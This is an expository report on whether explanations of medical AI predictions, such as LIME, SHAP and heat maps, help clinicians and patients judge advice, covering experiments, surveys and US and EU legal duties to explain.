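Xu and colleagues also tested when to show the advice. Half of the participants in each experiment made their own diagnosis before they saw the classifier's. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered the photograph with the advice hidden. The researchers recommend having people make their own diagnosis first, because someone who has committed to a diagnosis should notice more easily when the advice is wrong.

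The evidence for asking people to judge before they see the advice is mixed. Among lay people, seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Among physicians, written explanations produced the largest increase, 19 points. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, differing by half a point for lay people and two points for physicians. However, Xu and colleagues report worse results when wrong advice came first. Asking people to judge first takes little effort and may prevent some errors, but the experiment didn't show that it makes them more accurate overall.

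In this study, the similar photographs offered as an explanation all showed cases with the diagnosis that the classifier had predicted. A lay person can compare photographs without understanding a heat map, but this comparison could only support the prediction. If the classifier wrongly predicted melanoma, the participant saw several melanomas and none of the harmless moles that looked much the same. This may be why the photographs made wrong advice more harmful.

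A record of how often the classifier had been right about similar photographs could give a patient evidence for or against trusting its prediction. Suppose it is right about 83% of moles overall but was right about only 12 of the 30 past cases most like this one. A patient could tell from those two numbers that this prediction needs checking, but could not tell that from a list of highlighted patches. Accuracy probably does vary in this way, since Xu and colleagues found that their classifiers performed poorly on photographs with unusual symptoms or unexpected objects.

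Such a record would also have weaknesses. With 30 cases, the classifier's true accuracy on similar moles could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar, and if the software chose them by overall appearance, it could miss the one feature that misled the classifier. Hase and Bansal, Mertes and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues did not show participants such a record in their experiments, so its effect on people's decisions still needs to be compared with LIME's.

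## Experiments with clinicians

In Xu and colleagues' study of skin photographs, primary care physicians gained at least as much from a prediction alone as from one with an explanation. Experiments with other clinicians mostly had similar results. The explanations in these experiments were nearly always heat maps, SHAP charts or written text, so readers have to infer what the results mean for LIME.

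### Heat maps for a biased pneumonia model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps can protect clinicians from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be an underlying cause.

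The clinicians judged two patients without help, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. The predictions for three of these six patients came from a standard model, and those for the other three came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

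Clinicians working without AI were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how each kind of advice changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

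According to The Hospitalist, accuracy here means correct diagnoses divided by all assessments. With three assessments per patient, a fall of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong diagnosis for every three patients.

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of that loss, which wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the maps may have slightly increased the loss or recovered more than half of it. The evidence that they didn't make the biased models safe is much firmer. Clinicians shown heat maps were less accurate than clinicians with no AI, by 4.9 points even at the favourable end of that comparison's confidence interval.

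Based on the averages, software that showed only predictions would do more harm than good if more than about one patient in five received biased advice. With heat maps added, the threshold would be about one in three. Both figures are rough because the intervals around the averages are wide.

### Why the heat maps did not help more

Jabbour and colleagues only compared clinicians who saw heat maps with clinicians who didn't, so their results can't show whether the maps, the clinicians' training or the task was at fault.

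A clinician had to notice that the maps highlighted bones, realise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction should be ignored. To understand the fault, the clinician also had to guess that the bones revealed the patient's age. In the University of Michigan article, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

LIME would have had the same difficulty with these X-rays, because it could only have highlighted the patches that contained bone. It would have done better with a model that used a table of patient data, since the top bar could have been labeled "age > 80". But older people are more likely to get pneumonia, so many clinicians would have found that bar reasonable. They would also have needed to know that the model gave age far too much weight.

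Clearer heat maps might not have been enough either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so flaws in attribution software can't account for the result.

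Training is another possible remedy, and the Michigan team hopes its study will lead to more medical education about AI and bias. The husky experiment gives some support for training, because the students who spotted the snow had all taken a machine learning course. However, a warning made no difference to how people using SmoothGrad rated the faulty dog-breed classifier.

The task may also have hidden the problem, because each clinician saw only three biased predictions and had little chance to notice a pattern. Someone who looked through 20 maps from the age model, all with highlighted bones, would probably have become suspicious sooner.

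Doctors also have to look at an explanation before it can alert them to a problem. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), doctors wore eye trackers while they assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, each represented by a mannequin and a set of records. A researcher playing the bedside nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctors then received AI advice that was either safe or unsafe. In a pilot, other doctors had agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so the unsafe advice was recognisable. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

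The form of the maps still seems the most likely weak point in Jabbour's study, because clinicians had to infer the model's bias from the anatomy highlighted on them. A follow-up could test this by giving some clinicians the same biased prediction with a plain sentence, such as "this model's pneumonia score depends mainly on the patient's age". If their accuracy recovered, the problem would be the form of the maps; otherwise, it would be how people respond to advice.

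Smaller errors are even harder to catch. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one suspicion category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists read the images alone, with AI, and with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between sessions to reduce how much they remembered. A heat map is unlikely to expose this kind of error. It can show that the model responded to a lump, but it would look much the same whether the recommendation was correct or one category too high.

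### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Many studies compare doctors working alone with doctors who receive both a prediction and an explanation. Any improvement in these studies could come entirely from the prediction. A better design adds the prediction and the explanation separately.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to each grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons graded the scans first without help, then with an AI model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map.

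| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Prediction | 87.7% |
| Prediction and heat map | 88.5% |

Seeing the prediction improved the surgeons' accuracy significantly. The heat map added a further 0.8 points, or about seven more correct answers across 875 readings, which could easily be chance. The surgeons also saw the heat map last, so some of those seven could come from looking at the scan for longer.

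Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. If every change either corrected an error or introduced one, a net gain of seven would mean that the surgeons changed only about 18 of their 875 answers after seeing the heat map. About 12 or 13 of those changes would have been improvements, and five or six would have been new mistakes.

Jin and colleagues report that the model was 88.0% accurate. If it did equally well on the scans in the experiment, a surgeon who always agreed with it would have scored about as well as the average surgeon who saw both its predictions and the explanations. Explanations that showed surgeons when to overrule the model could have raised their accuracy above that level, but these didn't clearly do so.

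In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first on their own, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations as well. The predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations, which compared each image with typical examples, didn't significantly change how much the sonographers relied on the model or said they trusted it.

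The sonographers' confidence did change. Those who found the explanations helpful gave more high and more low confidence ratings, while the others mostly stayed in the middle of the scale. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* suggests that the first group used the explanations to adjust their confidence case by case. That would be valuable if the more confident estimates were also more accurate. But with only ten people divided into two groups, one or two individuals could account for the pattern.

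More explanation can reduce accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed help from an AI. The simplest version gave only the AI's output, and later versions added confidence scores, maps showing the tumour's location, and more detailed maps. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version.

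These results make it hard to credit SHAP with the gains in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*. Twenty physicians each predicted whether treatment would control the disease in ten patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Their sensitivity, the share of patients with controlled disease whom they correctly identified, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, but they did slightly worse on the other patients. The physicians never saw the predictions without SHAP, so the study can't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

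### Acceptance and shuffled explanations

Some experiments measure whether clinicians accept the advice instead of whether they decide correctly. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after receiving advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with an explanation in terms a clinician would use. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour one kind of advice.

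Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with SHAP or the result alone. This is useful to a developer whose tool gives good advice that clinicians don't use, but greater acceptance helps patients only when the advice is right.

The explanations being compared also differ in content, not just wording. A clinical explanation can give a sound medical reason that the model didn't use. Clinicians might reasonably prefer such a reason, but they would learn less from it about the model's faults.

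One way to test whether clinicians use the content of an explanation is to replace it with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this with an AI system for setting insulin doses, by shuffling which contribution was listed with which feature. A normal kidney test, for example, might then appear as the main reason for a high dose. Experts checked the shuffled lists to make sure none described a rare but plausible patient.

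Doctors worked through ten cases in three steps. They chose a dose on their own, chose again after seeing the AI's dose, and then saw the same AI dose with a shuffled explanation. Nobody told them it was false. Because only the explanation was faulty, a change in their dose at the last step can't be a response to a different recommendation.

A shuffled list is a better control than a blank screen because it looks as detailed and scientific as a genuine one. If doctors do equally well with both lists, the benefit comes from having a list rather than from its contents. If they do worse with the shuffled list, they are reading it, and a wrong explanation can harm a patient even when the recommended dose is right.

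The design also has weaknesses. It includes only ten cases, and the experts' check made the false lists easier to recognise than the errors a real explanation method might make. The developers scored the results with a measure that combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so the score could change even if every patient would have received the same dose.

The same test would suit LIME, whose lists sometimes vary without any shuffling. Researchers could show doctors lists from different runs for the same patient and see whether their treatment decisions changed. Any difference would be due to LIME's random sampling.

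### Results with correct advice

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is more favourable to explanations, but all the advice in the experiment was correct. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend that later studies include different kinds of AI error.

When advice is always correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, and a confident tone or a shuffled chart might do this as well as a faithful explanation. The written explanations in Xu and colleagues' study would have looked purely beneficial if lay people had seen only correct predictions. The strep throat result may still matter in practice, because doctors who ignore good advice also make avoidable mistakes, but it can't show whether the explanations would help anyone recognise bad advice.

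*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a company blog post, summarises a larger randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. This appears to be the trial described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Between February and August 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They read scans without AI, with AI predictions, and with both predictions and annotated images. The AI was right for 80% of the scans.

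The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct advice and annotations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, someone who reads 80% of scans correctly alone would read about 88% correctly with this help. Reading time fell by an average of 1.8 seconds, which wasn't statistically significant.

The odds ratio can't support the claim in the blog's title that explainable AI improves accuracy, because it compares annotated advice with no advice and counts only the cases where the advice was right. Measuring what the annotations added would require comparing annotated advice with predictions alone, including cases where the advice was wrong.

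The annotations may also have served a different purpose from a LIME explanation. When the AI marks where it has found blood on a scan, a radiologist can check by looking at that spot, but can't check a LIME patch this way because it describes the model rather than the patient. If such marks do help, software that points to suspected disease could be useful even if it reveals very little about how the model works.

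The trial's other main result, Yesil reports, is that rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) lowered overall performance more than following wrong advice (over-reliance). That result depends partly on how often the AI was right. Each clinician had about 40 scans with correct advice and ten with wrong advice, so someone who rejected 10% of the correct advice would make about four mistakes, while someone who followed 30% of the wrong advice would make three. With a less accurate model, over-reliance could easily become the bigger problem.

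*Calibrating Reliance* also found that doctors often ignore good advice. More than 300 medical professionals judged cases in six settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy, and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Clinicians relied on it appropriately much less than half of the time, and ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious mistake than following advice too readily.

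Clinicians in another study seem to have followed the AI very closely. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) warn of the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates unwarranted trust, even in incorrect advice. Ud Din and colleagues report that the ten clinicians in this study complied with the AI 86% of the time, but they describe this figure inconsistently, once as compliance with the AI's predictions in general and once as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases. That rate would be alarming if it applied to the model's mistakes, though it may be sensible across all predictions if the model is usually right.

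### Explanations written by language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how different forms of explanation from large language models, which can be in ordinary medical terms, affect radiologists' diagnoses. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the study, radiologists were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and they also relied on the model's advice more appropriately. They were at greater risk of following incorrect suggestions when they saw a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the findings.

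The second result is surprising because doctors use differential diagnoses every day, and a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. The familiar format may make the model look more competent than it is. Step-by-step reasoning may also give a radiologist more to check. If one step mentions fluid around the lung and the image shows none, the radiologist has a reason to reject the conclusion.

This is encouraging for written explanations but, as with the texts about moles, it isn't evidence that feature attributions help. A written chain of reasoning can help a doctor even if it poorly describes how the model reached its answer.

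### How few studies test LIME on clinicians' decisions

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI models for medical images. They found 51 studies, with a median of ten evaluators. They rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. These add up to 52, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

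Explanations look much better in the overall results than in the studies that tested safety.

| Outcome measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results in the top row overstate what explanations achieved, because the review accepts comparisons with doctors who had no AI at all. For example, it lists the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although nearly all of it came from the prediction. (The row's last four columns add up to 34, but they still mix the two kinds of comparison.)

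Both positive safety results came from designs intended to make clinicians think harder. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of highlights on the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians received arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples are more promising than attributions. Their strongest evidence is GANterfactual, the study by Mertes and colleagues that compared LIME with altered X-rays. They acknowledge that its participants were not experts, but they include all 118 in their total of 861 clinicians.

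The review's table of methods lists LIME in six studies. Only one of these, a 2025 study of hip X-rays by Feng and colleagues, is listed among those that explicitly measured decisions, and it also used Grad-CAM and SHAP. Two other decision studies used BayLIME, a variant of LIME that adds prior knowledge. In one of them, ten radiologists looked for prostate lesions and complained that the explanations highlighted the wrong places.

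None of the eight studies with a low risk of bias measured how LIME affects clinicians' decisions. Two of them, GANterfactual and a survey of 97 clinicians, included LIME. The survey asked the clinicians for their opinions of explanations but did not test their diagnoses.

The review covers only imaging, so it would exclude experiments with LIME on tables of patient data, which most clinical prediction models use. It may also omit relevant imaging studies. Ud Din and colleagues call the absence of randomised controlled trials a significant gap, but they don't cite Jabbour's randomised study of chest X-rays.

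Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations during real or nearly real patient care, and their results differ. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 physicians in an emergency department didn't change their diagnoses when they received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps for patients who might have COVID-19 pneumonia. A study at three centres found that AI with explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI, and almost no evidence on whether explanations improved patients' health.

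## Surveys, systems in use and legal duties to explain

Clinicians say that they want explanations, but an explanation doesn't stop many of them from believing a wrong diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about written and visual explanations of AI diagnoses. Of these, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. When the survey included false diagnoses, 50% of the physicians trusted them. (Thirty-three people can't split in half, so this is presumably an average over the different kinds of explanation.)

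The physicians gave their highest ratings to a box drawn on the image together with a written report. A box, unlike a LIME patch, marks a finding that a physician can check by looking.

### What clinicians say they need

A 2025 survey asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare four kinds of explanation for a model that makes predictions from intensive-care notes: LIME's weighted words, highlighted passages, records of similar patients and written reasons. The highlights came from the model's attention weights, which are numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each part of the text counts at one stage of the calculation.

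These four explanations contain different information, so there can be practical reasons to prefer one over another. Only LIME alters the note and runs the model again to see what changes. Attention weights come from inside the model, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* cites work by Jain and Wallace showing that very different attention patterns can produce equally good predictions. Similar patients give a nurse cases to compare with the current one, and written reasons are the easiest to read. A nurse could sensibly prefer either of these to LIME even if LIME described the model more accurately.

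Clinicians may also prefer more explanation when it has no downside for them. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh, all with less than five years of experience, chose between explanations of a model that predicts risk in pregnancy. Each made three choices, and 30 of the 42 choices favored a hybrid of several methods over a single method. Because each clinician chose three times, this is weaker evidence than 42 separate opinions. In the breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, more detailed explanations made clinicians less accurate, so designers can't safely rely on a preference for more detail.

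Clinicians ask for some information that a LIME list doesn't contain. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews from 2019 in which pathologists wanted to know what data a prostate cancer tool had learned from, and whether it tended to be cautious or liberal in its decisions. Both are facts about the whole model. LIME lists would not reveal the training data, however many a clinician read, but a developer could print both facts on one page.

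Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on an output within their normal work, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures more. A LIME chart is closer to what the experts wanted to provide. It can show low oxygen as the main reason for an alert, but not whether a nurse should call a doctor.

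An HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open the explanation if the model's risk score differed from their own impression, but probably not if the two matched. This saves time and makes sense for most patients. But if the clinician and the model are wrong in the same direction, the clinician will not open the explanation, even when it could have helped, such as when a LIME list shows the model relying on a clinic code.

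### Ratings of attributions, counterfactuals and rules

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* collected more detailed ratings from 39 nurses and physicians in intensive care and hospital medicine. Another 23 people started the survey but didn't finish it, perhaps because it took 48 minutes on average. The model was a neural network that used 55 features to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants read five synthetic cases and saw three explanations of each, in random order:

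- The attribution gave a score to each measurement. The researchers used integrated gradients, not LIME.
- The counterfactual replaced as few of the patient's measurements as possible with another patient's, until the predicted risk fell out of the top 5%.
- The rule listed conditions that would probably keep the patient in the top 5% whatever happened to the other measurements. It came from Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors.

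Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral and +1 is "I agree somewhat". These are the averages:

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

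Attributions ranked first on every statement, but their lead was only about 0.2 points on a scale spanning four points, after adjustment for differences such as the participants' roles and the order of the explanations. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, the differences on these three statements were no longer statistically significant.

The study also measured how much the explanations influenced participants, who ranked the five features they thought best indicated a high risk and could change their ranking after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.81 places after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. The paper presents this as a sign that explanations can improve decisions, but nobody checked whether the new rankings were better. The comparison also favoured attributions, because they showed five to seven features with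 a score for each, which almost answered the ranking question, while the other two types showed about four features on average.

The ratings for understanding need particular caution because clinicians could feel that they understood the model without being able to predict what it would do, as happened to Hase and Bansal's students with LIME on film reviews. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which covers integrated gradients, makes this a real possibility here. The clinicians also never saw a false alarm, since an expert had confirmed that all five patients would look high-risk. The ratings therefore can't show how much an explanation would have increased trust in a mistake.

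Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the top few features of an attribution. This is reasonable on a busy ward, but a short LIME list can omit the feature that matters most, such as asthma in the worked case. A developer could give clinicians a short list and auditors a long one. The paper also reports that clinicians generally prefer to see several types of explanation together, but only 18 of the 39 asked for this.

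The format of an explanation can matter more than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records how the output changes. Members of the public and medical students reported better comprehension and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear advantage was that of Occlusion-1 shown as text over SHAP shown as a chart. If survey respondents prefer a paragraph to LIME's bar chart, the reason may therefore be the format rather than LIME itself.

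Reviews can overstate differences in user ratings. In the GANterfactual experiment, the group shown counterfactual X-rays and the group shown LIME explanations trusted the system about equally, but Ud Din and colleagues write in their review that the counterfactuals beat LIME on every measure, including trust.

### Clinicians' views when explanations disagree

Explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model, so it matters what clinicians do when they notice. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early warning system. The prototype displayed the three factors that contributed most, according to two explanation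 methods, beside each alert.

In the first scenario, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the other method's three factors didn't include it. In the second, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct in both scenarios.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the prediction was accurate. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation and examine the patient to find out what was wrong. A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same clinical decision. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient or as one consideration among many.

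This is a sensible way to use an alert, and it makes LIME's instability less dangerous. If a nurse goes to the bedside whichever vital sign heads the list, a different list on the next run does little harm. But the explanation then adds little to the alert. The low risk also depends on the clinician knowing that the prediction is accurate, which the researchers had arranged in both scenarios. On a real ward, nobody knows this when the alert arrives, and a clinician might hope to use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is accurate.

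Some participants judged explanations by how well they matched what they already thought. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because its list "fits with my ground truth". Someone who picks the more agreeable of two lists will rarely learn anything unwelcome from it. Four participants did see value in a plausible explanation that challenged their view, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. (These figures count people who raised a point without being asked to vote on it, so the others may have agreed.)

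Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and become less important as clinicians gain experience with it. They may well be right, but they could not observe this change, because each clinician gave only one interview and was predicting how their trust would develop. None had used an AI-based decision support tool. Eleven had used simpler tools, and three worked with paper charts.

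In the interviews, ten participants also wanted explanations they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate instead of the length of the hospital stay, a known risk. Six wanted to see how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. LIME can show a trend only if the developer has included it as a column in the input data. It also measures how well its explanation fits the model, but not how certain the model's prediction is.

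### What patients say

Patients and doctors may want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning, and LIME provides neither kind of explanation.

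Patients could easily misread either a LIME list or a counterfactual. A patient told that low oxygen "contributed" to her risk score may take this as a statement about her lungs, and she may take "with a normal oxygen reading, your score would have been 30%" as a promise about treatment.

*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a 2026 survey of the public, asked people about decisions by a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator and a doctor with AI, in six scenarios including sepsis and lung cancer. It defined risk calculators as simple maths that can easily explain a prediction, and AI as a program that cannot always explain the rules it used. These definitions make the contrast clear to participants, but they also mean that the tools differ in both familiarity and explainability. If people trusted the calculator more, they might be responding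 to the explanation, the simplicity or the word "AI". A fourth option, AI with an explanation, would help to separate these effects.

Patients can't ask for an explanation of software they don't know about. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that 46% of the more than 3,400 American adults in a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll did not know whether their care had ever involved AI. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. According to Pew's Galen Stocking, people consider it extremely important that their health-care provider tell them about its use.

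### Scores on the ward and in the operating theatre

Hospitals already use prediction software that offers no explanation. One example in the anaesthesiology review is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure during surgery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it, but the review describes it as an undisclosed black box. Monitors that estimate the depth of anaesthesia from brain activity are also opaque and widely used.

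The review covers ten areas of prediction around surgery, and LIME isn't among the main explanation methods it lists for any of them. SHAP and simpler rankings of features are the most common. One web tool that predicts kidney injury is already available to clinicians but has no explanations for individual patients. Research papers on cleared software that guides ultrasound in regional anaesthesia use Grad-CAM overlays, but the companies have not publicly documented their explanation methods. A clinician who sees coloured regions in this software may have no way to find out how the software produced them.

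In the clinician study closest to testing a deployed display, the 39 nurses and physicians completed an online survey rating explanations of a neural network. The network was built for the same task as eCART, a deterioration score that hospitals have used in practice. The Australian prototype shows three contributing factors beside each alert and is intended for a pilot, but neither the survey nor the interviews about the prototype measured effects on patients.

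According to the review, no prospective trial has tested whether adding explanations to an AI system changes outcomes around surgery. The review cites a 2024 meta-analysis of several randomised trials in which management guided by algorithms was associated with better outcomes. Researchers therefore have trial evidence on the benefit of predictions, but not on whether explaining them adds any further benefit.

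A hospital with a deterioration score could fill this gap fairly easily by randomly assigning wards to see either the score alone or the score with a LIME list. It could then compare how quickly staff reviewed patients, how many false alarms led to treatment, and how many patients died. Detecting a difference in deaths might need a very large trial, but the other two outcomes wouldn't, and they would be more useful than another survey of whether clinicians like the list.

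### The American test: can a clinician review the basis?

The FDA doesn't require an explanation of each prediction for clearance, as the Hypotension Prediction Index shows. Under American law, explanations mainly help determine which software needs FDA oversight. The anaesthesiology review uses the Index as an example, yet it suggests that regulators now demand explainability and that black-box models are becoming harder to get approved.

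Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software doesn't count as a medical device. To be exempt, it must support health professionals rather than patients, and it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In guidance on this test, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software does with its inputs, which data it draws on and how well it performed in validation, and that they alert users to missing patient information.

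A LIME list would supply only a small part of this. It shows which features influenced one prediction, but not the training data, validation results or missing values, and it doesn't let a clinician work out the recommendation for themselves. In the worked case, a doctor could add up LIME's weights without learning why asthma lowers the predicted risk or whether it should. A published formula such as the KFRE for kidney failure comes much closer to passing, because a doctor can calculate the result and look up the studies behind it.

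Many products are medical devices however well they explain their output. These include software that reads X-rays, with or without highlighted patches, and software that advises patients directly. The FDA has also taken the view that clinicians have no time for an independent review in an emergency, which makes alerts for rapid deterioration less likely to pass the test. A product that fails can still be sold if its developer follows the rules for medical devices, as the maker of the Hypotension Prediction Index did.

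### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The organisation using the system must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

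This right doesn't cover most diagnostic software. Article 86 covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and the medical ones are limited to triage of emergency patients, eligibility for public health services, and risk assessment or pricing for health insurance. A model that detects pneumonia is normally high-risk for a different reason, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Its developer must make the output clear enough for a hospital to interpret and use properly, and must allow for human oversight. The developer owes these duties to the hospital, and they don't require LIME or any other specific method.

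In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses such as triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

An emergency department that used a triage model could include a LIME list in an Article 86 explanation. The list could show a patient that her normal oxygen level was the main reason for her low priority. But only the hospital could tell her what role the model had played, such as whether a nurse had assessed her first or was free to overrule the score.

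The list could also leave out a patient's best ground for complaint. If a European health service used a cost-predicting program like the American one, a patient it turned down could receive a faithful list and still not know that the program had ranked her by cost.

### The EU court's ruling on automated decisions

Patients may have another right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22 on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate.

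The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which will weigh the two sides' interests.

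A LIME list has some advantages under this ruling because it is short, it names the data that mattered, and a company can produce one without publishing its model. But the court suggested something closer to a counterfactual than to a LIME weight. In the worked case, a hospital that relied on LIME's weight for low oxygen would tell the patient that a normal reading would lower her score by almost 19 points, when the true figure is 15. Rerunning the model with the normal reading would give the correct figure.

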